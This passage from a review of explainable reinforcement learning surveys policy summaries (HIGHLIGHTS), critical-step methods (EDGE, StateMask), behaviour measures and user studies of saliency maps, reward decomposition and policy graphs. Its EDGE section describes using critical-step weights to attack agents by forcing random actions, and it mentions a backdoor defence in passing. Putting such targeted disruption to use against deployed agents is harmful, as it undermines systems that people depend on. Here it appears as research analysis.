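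Terra and colleagues ran tests in three open-source environments and a telecommunications application. They conclude that the rules perform well enough on certain tasks, and suggest that they could replace the original agent there. But a good reward doesn't prove that the rules describe the original agent, and the same is true of substitute agents that act from a policy graph.

### Showing selected moments

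A user can also learn about an agent by watching it, but complete recordings are long and mostly uneventful. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, proposed research on how to select what people should see. One of the first algorithms for this was HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare to the videos that sports scouts make of a player's games. It measures the importance of a state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values:

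I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The algorithm runs the agent and keeps a fixed number of clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the algorithm replaces that state's clip with one of the new state. For Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each. Every clip continued for ten states after the important one so that viewers could see the outcome. The important states were typically moments when a ghost was close or the agent could eat one.

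Unlike all the graphs above, a clip shows a real sequence of states, so grouping cannot distort which state follows which. In the production task, a complete clip from state 0000 would show the agent making item 4 twice.

But the selection distorts how common the different situations are. For an agent that always takes the best action, I(s) equals VIPER's weight:

| States | Best Q | Worst Q | I(s) | Share of steps |
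|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 20% |
| 0111 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| 0010, 0110 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 30% |
| 0001, 0101 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 20% |
| 0000, 0100 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 10% |

With enough runs, every clip in the summary will be about state 0011. A viewer will never see the agent with item 2, although it holds that item in half of all runs.

Viewers can't use the clips to estimate how often a situation occurs, because the algorithm selects the highest-scoring clips instead of a representative sample. Suppose one agent nearly hits a pedestrian in one drive out of ten and another in one out of a thousand. If the algorithm simulates enough drives, both summaries may consist of five near misses. Even for the same agent, the share of near misses in a summary can rise with the number of simulated drives. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a summary should tell viewers how likely each situation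 is, so that they don't give any single event too much or too little weight.

A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, makes the clips more varied. It compares a new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, so a less important but different situation can stay in the summary. In experiments with users, this version helped people tell similar agents apart. However, the summary still doesn't show how often situations occur.

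The measure of importance has other weaknesses. State 0011 scores 4 only because of a2, and without that action it would score 1 like all the other states. Amir and Amir warn that in tasks with many actions, the worst action may be one the agent would never consider. They suggest using the variance of the Q-values or the regret instead.

The Q-values are also the agent's own estimates. If a badly trained driving agent's Q-values are the same whether or not it brakes for a pedestrian, that moment's importance score will be close to zero, and the summary may leave out the situation a supervisor most needs to see. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce this risk.

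## What if the question is about one episode or a recurring habit?

A developer who has watched an agent lose a game of Pong may want to know where the game went wrong. An explanation of one action helps only if the developer already knows which action to ask about. A summary of the policy describes what the agent usually does, not what happened in this game. Other questions, such as why a warehouse robot keeps driving too fast towards people, concern many episodes but only a small part of the policy.

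### Finding the steps that decided the outcome

Saulières describes a group of methods that pick out the most important steps, states or actions in a sequence. His example is *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which records many episodes of an agent and fits a model that predicts each episode's final reward. The method needs only the states, actions and rewards, not the policy or its Q-values.

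A neural network first summarises each step together with the steps before it. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs, then turns each summary into a single number fₜ. It takes into account which steps resemble each other and which whole episodes do. The last part of the model is a weighted sum, so a person can read it:

predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

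The weight wₜ gives the importance of step t. If the game can only be won or lost, the model converts such sums into a probability for each result.

In a game of Pong that the agent won, the most important steps were those in which it hit a ball that the opponent could barely reach. In a game it lost, the most important steps were the last few, when it missed the ball. Those steps show when the agent lost, but an earlier move may have put the paddle in the wrong place.

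The weights are also the same for every episode, so w₅₀ applies to step 50 of every game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate most strongly with the highly weighted ones. They also built a version with separate weights for each episode, but their main tests use the shared weights. Shared weights can work because an agent's games tend to start in similar states and continue under the same policy.

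### Replaying the episode with a change

A step can predict the result without influencing it. To test for influence, someone has to change the agent's actions, and editing the recording is not enough because a different action leads to different states afterwards. Guo and colleagues therefore create a counterfactual sequence, a version of the episode in which the agent acts differently for a while:

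1. Take the K most important steps and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the agent's policy finish the game, and compare the final reward with the original one.

The explanation's score is log(p_l) − log(p_d), where p_l is the length of the run as a share of the episode and p_d is the change in reward as a share of the largest possible change. A low score means a few random actions changed the result a lot. EDGE had the best scores in all three main test games.

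In the production task, for example, the agent's run from state 0000 has a return of −3. Suppose that at a single step the agent takes one of the three other actions at random, then follows its policy again.

| Step | State | Agent's action | Average return after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | a4 | −4 |
| 2 | 0001 | a3 | −4 |
| 3 | 0010 | a4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0011 | a1 | −5 |

The last step matters most because a2 would use up both ingredients. A model fitted to recordings of this agent could easily miss that. The starting state alone determines the return of every run, so the model could predict all the returns perfectly by giving weight only to the first step. The answer also depends on the outcome in question. No step is decisive for whether the agent makes item 1 at all, because the agent recovers from any single mistake.

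When the environment is random, one replay can mislead. With ρ = 0.2, item 4 survives one time in five when the agent makes item 3. Suppose it disappeared in the original run, and the agent wastes the first step of the replay. If item 4 then happens to survive, the return is again −3 and the mistake seems to have cost nothing. Comparing averages avoids this. Ruggeri and colleagues estimate the expected outcome at each future step, both for the action the agent took and for alternatives. For the probability that the agent has finished, the comparison in state 0000 would be:

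| First action | After 3 steps | After 4 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| a1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

Guo and colleagues also used their weights to attack agents. They found the 30 steps that were most often critical in games an agent had won, then forced it to act randomly at those steps in new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 when other methods chose the steps. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated robot tries to run past another, the win rate fell by 35 points, compared with 29 to 34. According to tests in the supplement to *EDGE*, the 35-point drop was significantly larger than the drop for only one of the four other methods.

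Repairing an agent was harder. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at five critical steps, stored any actions that turned a loss into a win, and had the agent use them whenever it reached the same state again. Its win rate rose by only 1 to 3 points.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses random actions to find the important steps. It trains a second network that decides, in each state, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network learns to do this as often as it can without changing the agent's expected total reward, and the steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. Cheng and colleagues report higher fidelity than EDGE, which they criticise as ineffective for long episodes. But StateMask needs to run the agent in its environment,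 while EDGE can be fitted to recordings. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a defence against hidden backdoors in agents, still uses EDGE's procedure to build its model.

### Where the agent is heading

Someone watching an unfinished episode may want to know what the agent is working towards. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) answer this by collecting all the states within a fixed number of moves of the current one, dividing them into groups, and selecting "strategic states" in each group as intermediate goals.

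Their grouping depends on where the policy leads. They give each transition a length of −log p, where p is its probability under the policy, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. States belong together if likely paths connect them, even if the agent takes different actions there. For each state s in a group Φ, they then count

C(s, Φ) = the number of most likely paths from other states in Φ to states outside Φ that pass through s

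A strategic state has a high count and isn't close to the other strategic states of its group.

The run from 0000 has four states followed by the end state. If the first group is 0000, 0001 and 0010, all paths from 0000 and 0001 to the two states outside the group pass through 0010, so its count is 4. The count is 2 for 0001 and 0 for 0000. This makes 0010 the strategic state, and the explanation is that the agent is trying to get item 3. This is more informative than "it makes item 4 because it doesn't have one". But if the first group contained only 0000 and 0001, the strategic state would be 0001. In a single line of states, the strategic state is always the last one before the group's boundary, so the explanation depends on where the algorithm draws that boundary.

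In a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doorways. In a game where the agent has to get through a door, they showed that if the door was locked, the agent looked for the key and picked it up, and if it was unlocked, the agent looked for the door and went through it. Two agents trained on a small version of Pac-Man, one to eat food and one to hunt the ghost, had different strategic states.

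These are sensible intermediate goals, though Luss and colleagues chose the number of groups so that people could understand the result. The limit of N moves (six in the door game and eight in Pac-Man) keeps the calculation manageable, but a goal more than N moves away can't appear in the explanation.

### Segments that serve different objectives

Some agents have several objectives, and the user sets how much each one counts. *TREX* (2026) presents a method for finding which parts of such an agent's behaviour serve which objective. The method cuts recorded episodes into overlapping 20-step segments and clusters similar ones. It then trains a substitute policy on all the segments, and further policies on data that each time leaves out one cluster.

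One of the test agents controls a simulated two-legged robot that has to run fast and save energy. With equal weights on the two objectives, the returns were:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| all segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

In cluster 0 the robot takes short, slow hops, and without them the new policy is faster but uses more energy. In cluster 2 it takes long, fast strides, and without them the new policy is slower but uses less energy. Cluster 1 is an exception, since it also contains long, fast strides, yet removing it made the policy faster.

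With a weight of 0.75 on speed, removing any one cluster changed each return by less than 5%. The results also describe the substitutes, not the original agent, whose return for speed was 1,975 with equal weights. Each policy has only one reported return per objective, so it's unclear how much the returns would vary if someone retrained the policy.

### When no single choice needs explaining

The clusters in *TREX* recur across episodes, but a user can't choose a habit and ask for its cause. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that can choose from millions of songs and works well, except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for 10% of queries. Nothing is wrong with the song, so a single recommendation of it needs no explanation. An explanation of the whole policy would mostly concern the other 90% of queries.

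They call such a pattern a behaviour and give it four properties. It consists of actions the agent tends to choose, recurs in many episodes, can be strong or weak, and is limited to certain states or certain parts of the action. They take this view from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described being a smoker as being likely to smoke in certain conditions.

To make a behaviour something that researchers can measure, they define a behaviour measure as any function

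m: Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies. A larger m(π) means that policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. In practice, they calculate m(π) as an average over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating by a self-driving car, the set contains situations in which the car ahead is close, and the measure is the average of 1 − π(slow down). If the agent slows down with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in four such situations, then

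m(π) = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.4

Even in this simple case, the measure can be wrong. In the fourth situation, the agent may nearly always move into an empty lane, which counts as tailgating even though it isn't.

A user can also measure a contrast between two actions as the difference in their probabilities. If the agent overtakes with probability 0.7 and stays in its lane with probability 0.2, the question "why does it overtake rather than stay in its lane?" becomes "why is m(π) = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 so high?"

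For the recommender, m(π) is the average probability of the song over a set of queries. It is 0.1 if the song has a probability of 0.1 for every query, but also if the recommender always plays the song for one query in ten and never for the others, so m(π) alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. In the second case, an ordinary explanation of a single decision might be enough, because the developer could ask what is special about the queries that get the song.

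### Why is the number high?

Rachum and colleagues propose three ways to answer this question, each based on an existing method. They analyse how each method would have to change but don't implement the changes, so there are no results yet.

The first traces the behaviour to training data. Each record of the agent's experience pushes the network's parameters in some direction, and its influence is

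Iᵢ = ∇m(π) · ∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the training objective for record i. The influence is positive if the record pushed the parameters in a direction that also raises m(π). For the recommender, the records with the highest scores might come from a group of users who kept replaying the song. The calculation covers only one round of training, however. If an update made the recommender play the song more often and so collect more data about it, the calculation would miss that effect.

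We can also trace the behaviour to features of the observations by replacing the expected return with m(π) in Beechey and colleagues' Shapley values. This can work for tailgating, where the observations come only from situations with a car close ahead. But it fails for the recommender if the observations are a representative sample of its queries, because every feature then gets a score of zero. Contributions to an action's probability cancel out for the same reason when we average them over all the states an agent visits.

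The third method looks for the smallest change of policy that brings the measure to a chosen level m*. It minimises

|m(π) − m*| + k · D(π₀, π)

where π₀ is the original policy, D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the original ones, and k sets how much this distance counts. This would separate the two recommenders. To halve m(π), it would lower the song's probability for every query in one case, and only for the one query in ten in the other. The result shows what would have to change but not how the behaviour arose, and several different changes may be equally small.

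### What the number leaves out

Because the set of observations is fixed, calculating m(π) doesn't require running the agent, and the result has no random error. The result also doesn't depend on what the agent's actions lead to. Suppose an agent in the production task takes a2 by mistake in 10% of its visits to state 0011 and otherwise acts optimally. Then m(π) = π(a2 | 0011) = 0.1. Each mistake delays the agent by four steps if ingredients always disappear and by one step if they always survive, but the measure is 0.1 in both environments. The measure also doesn't show how often the agent reaches 0011.

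Choosing the observations is difficult for more complex behaviour, such as Rachum and colleagues' example of overtaking. If the observations show a car 20 metres ahead, the measure will be low for an agent that overtakes just as often but waits until the gap is 10 metres. An agent may never encounter some of the observations, and its action probabilities for those can be arbitrary. Overtaking also takes several actions in a row, so the measure has to combine them. Rachum and colleagues think these problems are solvable, but only with much more complicated measures.

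Their example is a measure of collisions in a highway simulator, based on six hand-picked situations in which the agent crashed within two steps. Late in training, the agent began to drive faster and crash more often. They attribute this to the reward for speed, which outweighed the penalty for the extra collisions. But they learned this by comparing the rewards during training, not from the measure.

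### Can a policy graph find a habit that nobody specified?

A behaviour measure is useful only once someone has noticed the behaviour, and a graph of recorded transitions might help them notice it. Take the agent that sometimes takes a2 in state 0011. If we use the four groups of the fine chain and start runs from random states, the graph has an unexpected arrow from "3 and 4" back to "neither 3 nor 4". A developer who saw the arrow could then define m(π) and ask for the cause, without having suspected the habit beforehand.

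The arrow's probability is only about 5%, because the group also includes 0111, where the agent never makes this mistake. Zahavy and colleagues left out transitions below 10%, so a graph drawn by their rule would omit the arrow. Topin and Veloso's method requires a deterministic policy. If someone met this requirement by keeping only the agent's most probable action in each state, the habit would disappear before the algorithm ran.

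The recommender is a harder case because the song would appear in a graph only if each song counted as a separate action, and a graph with millions of actions is unreadable. A program could instead list the actions that are unusually common across unrelated groups of states, but someone would have to decide what counts as unusual.

Rachum and colleagues mention a method by Rishav and colleagues that finds behaviours automatically. It converts recorded sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes and clusters them into recurring patterns. As with the clusters in *TREX*, nobody has to describe these patterns in advance, but a person still has to look at each one and judge whether it is a habit worth explaining.

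## Which kind of explanation helps people understand an agent?

A fidelity test can show that an explanation is true of the agent, but not that anyone learns from it. To find out whether people do, researchers give different explanations to different groups, then ask every group the same questions about the agent. These questions may be about what the agent will do next, what its strategy or priorities are, or which of two agents plays better. Which explanation helps most depends on the question.

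### Predicting a move from a saliency map

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man on 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh. They first checked whether people could connect the maps with the game. Participants watched a five-second clip twice, looked at three maps and judged whether the maps came from that clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

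In the main test, participants watched ten new clips that stopped just before Ms. Pac-Man had to choose a direction. Half of the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of each clip, and the other half saw the saliency maps for those frames. The group with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. If the reported spreads of 12.8 and 10.4 percentage points are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +9 points. The maps also replaced the screenshots, so the people who saw maps could not see the walls or what each object was at the moment of decision.

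The two groups did better on different clips. In one, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. She went down, as 60% of the people who saw maps expected, while 75% of those who saw screenshots expected her to go left. People who saw maps also did better on one other clip, and people who saw screenshots did better on a third. None of these three differences would be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing ten clips separately. But a test across all the clips (p = 0.005) suggests that the maps helped people predict some moves and made others harder to predict.

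### Predicting new decisions from old explanations

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value by type of reward. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and, at each decision, has to attack one of four surrounding objects, such as enemy forts and friendly towns. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward-decomposition bar charts, one saw both and one saw neither.

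Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation. An explanation could therefore help only if people learned something from it that applied to later decisions.

No group improved over the session, and no explanation was best throughout. In four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. In three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations chose that target for this reason, while one with both explanations tried to combine several rules about health and sides and chose wrongly.

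When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In one such case, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these participants needed the saliency maps to notice how much the agent's own health mattered.

The reward bars seemed most useful in the three decisions with an enemy tank. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, but many participants expected it to protect its friends by attacking the tank. The two groups with reward bars had the highest accuracy in all three decisions. None of the agent's six reward types mentions tanks, so these participants may have used the labels on the bars to work out that the agent would ignore them. But in two of the three decisions, neither group's accuracy was above 25%.

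Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over all 14 decisions would have cancelled out these effects, so they looked for patterns in individual decisions. These patterns are useful hypotheses, but they need testing on new decisions. Anderson and colleagues also cite an online experiment with 120 people on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which explanations of single decisions did improve predictions. Those participants chose from a short list of actions, whereas participants in Anderson and colleagues' study could choose any action open to the agent.

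### Describing an agent after seeing its decisions

After the last decision, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent worked. They gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies rather than friends.
- It prefers large, healthy targets.

They also gave small bonuses for subtler points and took off small amounts for mistakes.

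The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between all participants who had seen reward bars and all those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086).

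Explanations of single decisions therefore helped people describe the whole agent but did not reliably help them predict its next move. The two tasks require different knowledge. A person can learn that the agent pursues a high score and favors large targets without knowing which of these will determine its move when they conflict.

But the scoring may have favoured the reward bars. The tutorial described them as the AI's prediction of its future score, which almost reveals that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars.

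More convincing evidence for the bars comes from a fault in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, though it never seemed to attack a friend if it had an alternative. It predicted these penalties because it had sometimes acted at random during training and hit its friends, and its learning algorithm included those losses in the Q-values. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. People who only watched the agent play had little chance of noticing it, because the fault was in the agent's predictions rather than its choice of targets.

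The corresponding evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so even if the maps had no effect, ten or more of the fifteen would have seen them about 15% of the time.

### What a second explanation costs

More information also takes more effort to use. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, analyses a standard workload questionnaire. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation.

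The group with both explanations spent more time on each decision than the sum of the times for the game, the maps and the bars would predict. They reached the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. This may be partly because they could look at up to four rows of saliency maps, while the group with only maps had one row. The experiment therefore can't separate the effort of combining two kinds of explanation from the effort of reading more maps.

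Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for an explanation when they need one. This would avoid burdening them in easy cases, but people who are confident but wrong would see no reason to ask. For example, many of the participants who expected the agent to attack the tank might not have asked.

### Finding the next action on a policy graph

McCalmone and colleagues compared their CAPS graphs, whose nodes are described in words, with two earlier kinds of policy graph. They chose Mountain Car because the agent's actions are counterintuitive to people who would drive straight towards the flag.

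In the study, 120 online workers gave 163 answers. Each worker saw a picture of the car in the valley, along with one of the three graphs or none. The first question was which node of the graph matched the picture. The second was what the agent would do next. Workers who chose the wrong node were told the right one before they answered the second question.

| Graph | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
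|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

In their abstract, McCalmone and colleagues report 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but these figures cover only the 20 slowest answers in each group. Leaving out quick answers may remove careless workers, but the time people take can also depend on the graph they read. The figures for all answers, 70% and 16%, are safer to use and still show a large advantage for CAPS.

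The car has three actions, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. People without a graph did far worse because their intuition about the task was wrong. With Topin and Veloso's graph, they did about as well as guessing, even after learning the right node. That could mean they misread the graph or that the graph had the wrong action for the picture.

The experiment shows that people need labels to find their place in a graph. Topin and Veloso's graph had neither words nor pictures, and only one of the 39 answers for it identified the right node. The experiment doesn't show that CAPS groups the states better, because only its graph came with descriptions in words. The graph of Zahavy and colleagues used pictures. Comparing the groupings would require the same kind of labels on all three graphs. Topin and Veloso's algorithm records which features define each group, so a developer could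 turn those features into labels.

*ATA*, which retrains the agent to make its graph easier to read, reports that users' predictions became 35.7% more accurate on average. An accuracy of 50% would rise to about 68% if this is a relative improvement, or to about 86% if it means percentage points. The method changes the agent as well as the graph, so people may have done better partly because the new agent is easier to predict.

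Questions about the next action can't test whether a graph's arrows are right, as the coarse chain of the production task shows. McCalmone and colleagues didn't ask questions about later steps, for which a Markov chain is most useful.

### Choosing which moments people see

Explaining single decisions requires choosing which ones to explain. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether this choice matters more than the explanation itself. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty of 100 when a ghost caught it.

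The 133 participants, recruited online, saw five short clips of each agent. Half saw important and varied moments chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV algorithm. The other half saw moments drawn at random from the agent's play, so common situations were more likely to appear. Within each half, some participants saw saliency maps drawn over the clips and others did not, which gave four groups of 33 or 34 people.

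In the first task, participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. Two of the researchers had decided on the correct answers before the experiment. Participants who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips selected the objects significantly more accurately than those who saw random clips, whether or not the clips had saliency maps.

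In the second task, participants compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would rather have play on their behalf. Huber and colleagues used these choices as an indirect measure of whether people trusted the right agent, meaning the one with the higher average score over 10,000 steps. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown HIGHLIGHTS clips chose the better agent significantly more often than those shown random clips.

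Saliency maps made no significant difference in either task, though there were weak signs of a benefit. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips with maps tended to write the best descriptions of the agents' strategies. The maps also seemed to help people choose the better agent if they saw random clips, but not if they saw HIGHLIGHTS clips.

The participants' comments suggest why the saliency maps helped so little. Most people didn't mention the maps when justifying their answers. The marked regions kept changing as the clip played, which made them hard to follow. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the whole board or one that focused on a small area. A saliency map for an image classifier only has to show which object led to the label, but here people also had to work out how the marked regions affected the agent's later behaviour.

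The saliency maps did help some people see that the agent relied heavily on Ms. Pac-Man's position. Huber and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show what information an agent uses, while well-chosen clips show what it is trying to do. This is a plausible interpretation of what participants wrote, but they did not test it.

Their experiment also affects how we should interpret others. Anderson and colleagues chose their 14 decisions to include every type of object and several similar situations. People who learned from saliency maps in that experiment might have learned less if the decisions had been chosen at random.

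Huber and colleagues also describe earlier experiments, by Huang and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues, in which people saw a summary made of a few examples and had to predict the agent's actions in other states. People did better when the examples suited the way they generalise. But people seem to generalise differently in different tasks, so there may be no single way of choosing examples that works for every task.

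### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues repeated the design with reward decomposition instead of saliency maps. They recruited 164 people online for each of two environments. After they removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 remained for the highway environment and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

Participants had to work out each agent's priorities. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, they chose the one the agent prioritized or said that it was indifferent between them. Each agent's summary covered eight situations on the highway or five in Ms. Pac-Man, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Some participants saw these situations as short clips, while others saw a still image of each with a bar chart of the decomposed Q-values.

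The table shows the main comparisons. Where it gives a p-value, the first group in the row did better.

| Comparison | Highway | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| random moments with bars, random clips | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
| random moments with bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips | p = 0.017 | p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips | no significant difference | p = 0.002 |
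| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars, random moments with bars | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Reward decomposition helped in both Ms. Pac-Man and the highway environment. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when it was shown without the reward decomposition bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that the agents' behaviour on the highway varies too little for it to matter which moments are shown.

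The most surprising result is in the second row. People who saw explanations of a few randomly chosen decisions understood the agent's priorities better than people who saw a summary designed to show its strategy. Single-decision explanations can therefore be more useful than a policy summary for answering a question about the whole agent. This is probably because an agent's priorities affect most of its decisions, so bar charts for a few decisions can show what they are. The same approach wouldn't work for some other facts about a policy, such as the order of the agent's actions in the production task.

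Septon and colleagues also looked for cases where combining HIGHLIGHTS and bars helped. They point to a highway agent called "Fast and Furious", which received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills.

| Explanation | Fast and Furious, success rate | 95% interval | Blue-ghost agent, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
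| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.69 | 0.31 |
| random moments with bars | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 | 0.30 |
| random clips | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 | 0.12 |

The combination has the highest success rate for Fast and Furious, one of the four highway agents. This result is at most suggestive, because the combination's interval overlaps most of the interval for bars alone, and the combination showed no significant advantage on average across all four agents.

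The results were even weaker for the blue-ghost agent, where no group did better than the score of about 0.33 expected from guessing among three possible answers. HIGHLIGHTS may have made people less likely to give the wrong answer, but they still couldn't reliably identify the agent's priority.

### When the question favours the explanation

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have given reward decomposition an advantage. They asked participants which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars showed the rewards side by side. People who saw clips had to infer the answer from the agent's movements.

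In Ms. Pac-Man, the reward weights alone don't determine what an agent prefers, so Septon and colleagues decided on the correct answers by looking at each agent's Q-values and actions in several full games. The participants with bars saw some of those Q-values, which gave them an advantage over people who saw only the actions. The highway test doesn't have this problem because the rewards used in training determined the correct answers.

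The people with bars also looked at still images, while the people without them watched clips. Septon and colleagues chose still images because motion had made saliency maps hard to read in the earlier experiment by Huber and colleagues. The better results with bars could come partly from the still images, which gave people more time to study each situation but left out what happened before and after.

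Saliency maps have an advantage for showing what information an agent uses, because people can see it directly on the map. According to Anderson and colleagues, Greydanus and colleagues found that the maps helped people without AI training recognise agents that relied on the hint pixels. To predict a move, people must also work out what the agent will do with the information.

A question can be worth asking even if it favours one explanation. A company that wants to know whether its driving agent puts speed above safety should use the explanation that best answers that question. But answering it well does not show that the same explanation also helps people predict what the car will do at the next junction.

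### Satisfaction and accuracy

People's ratings of an explanation can be a poor guide to what they learned from it, though ratings are easier to collect than test results. Septon and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanations from 1 to 7. In Ms. Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS clips and both kinds of summary with bars had average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39, while random clips averaged 4.93. Yet the people with bars were much more accurate than those with HIGHLIGHTS clips. On the highway, accuracy differed between groups but ratings didn't.

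Participants also rated their confidence in their answers, and again the more accurate groups weren't clearly more confident. This matters if a supervisor has to decide whether to rely on an agent, because someone who has misunderstood its priorities may feel as sure as someone who has understood them.

Satisfaction and accuracy sometimes go together. In the first task of the experiment by Huber and colleagues, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips were both more accurate and more satisfied. But a developer who has only satisfaction ratings can't tell whether the more satisfied people were also more accurate.

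### How far the results extend

The participants were mostly students or online workers who had never seen the agents before, though 97 of the 124 in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games. The results may not hold for developers, who know how the agent was trained and can spend days on a single fault. A developer might get more from a saliency map than someone new to them.

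The environments were also much simpler than most settings where people would need an explanation. Mountain Car has two state variables and three actions, and the tank game had only four targets at each decision. Anderson and colleagues kept their game small so that everyone would face the same choices and nobody would miss an important event. That made the groups easier to compare, but it leaves open whether people could use the same bar charts with dozens of reward types or hundreds of actions.

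Screening out participants can also affect the results. Septon and colleagues removed 37 of the 164 people in the highway experiment but only five in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. They based one cut-off on the average completion time in each group, which is sensible because some explanations take longer to read. But if an explanation made more people give up and answer quickly, removing those people would make the explanation look better than it is.

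### A comparison that is still missing

None of the experiments by Iyer, Anderson, McCalmone, Huber, Septon and their colleagues compared a group given an Abstract Policy Graph with a group given a single-decision explanation on the same questions. McCalmone and colleagues compared graphs only with other graphs or with nothing. Septon and colleagues compared reward decomposition, a single-decision explanation, with a policy summary made of clips. Their result doesn't show whether reward decomposition would also beat a graph, which contains transition probabilities that five clips can't provide.

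The production task shows what a fair comparison would have to include. One group could see, for each of the eight states, the agent's action and the items that affect it. Another could see the fine chain with its nodes described in words. The questions would have to cover more than one kind of knowledge:

| Question | Answer | Group with single-decision explanations | Group with the fine chain |
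|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do in 0110? | a4 | can read it off | can read it off |
| Which missing item would change the action in 0010? | item 4 | can read it off | has to compare two nodes |
| How many actions remain from 0000? | four | needs the production rules | can count the nodes |

If the experiment used only the first question, both groups could answer perfectly. The second question would favour the single-decision explanations, and the third would favour the chain. The researchers would also have to decide whether to teach everyone the production rules. If they did, people in the first group could work out the remaining actions step by step, so the researchers should record both the time and accuracy of each answer.
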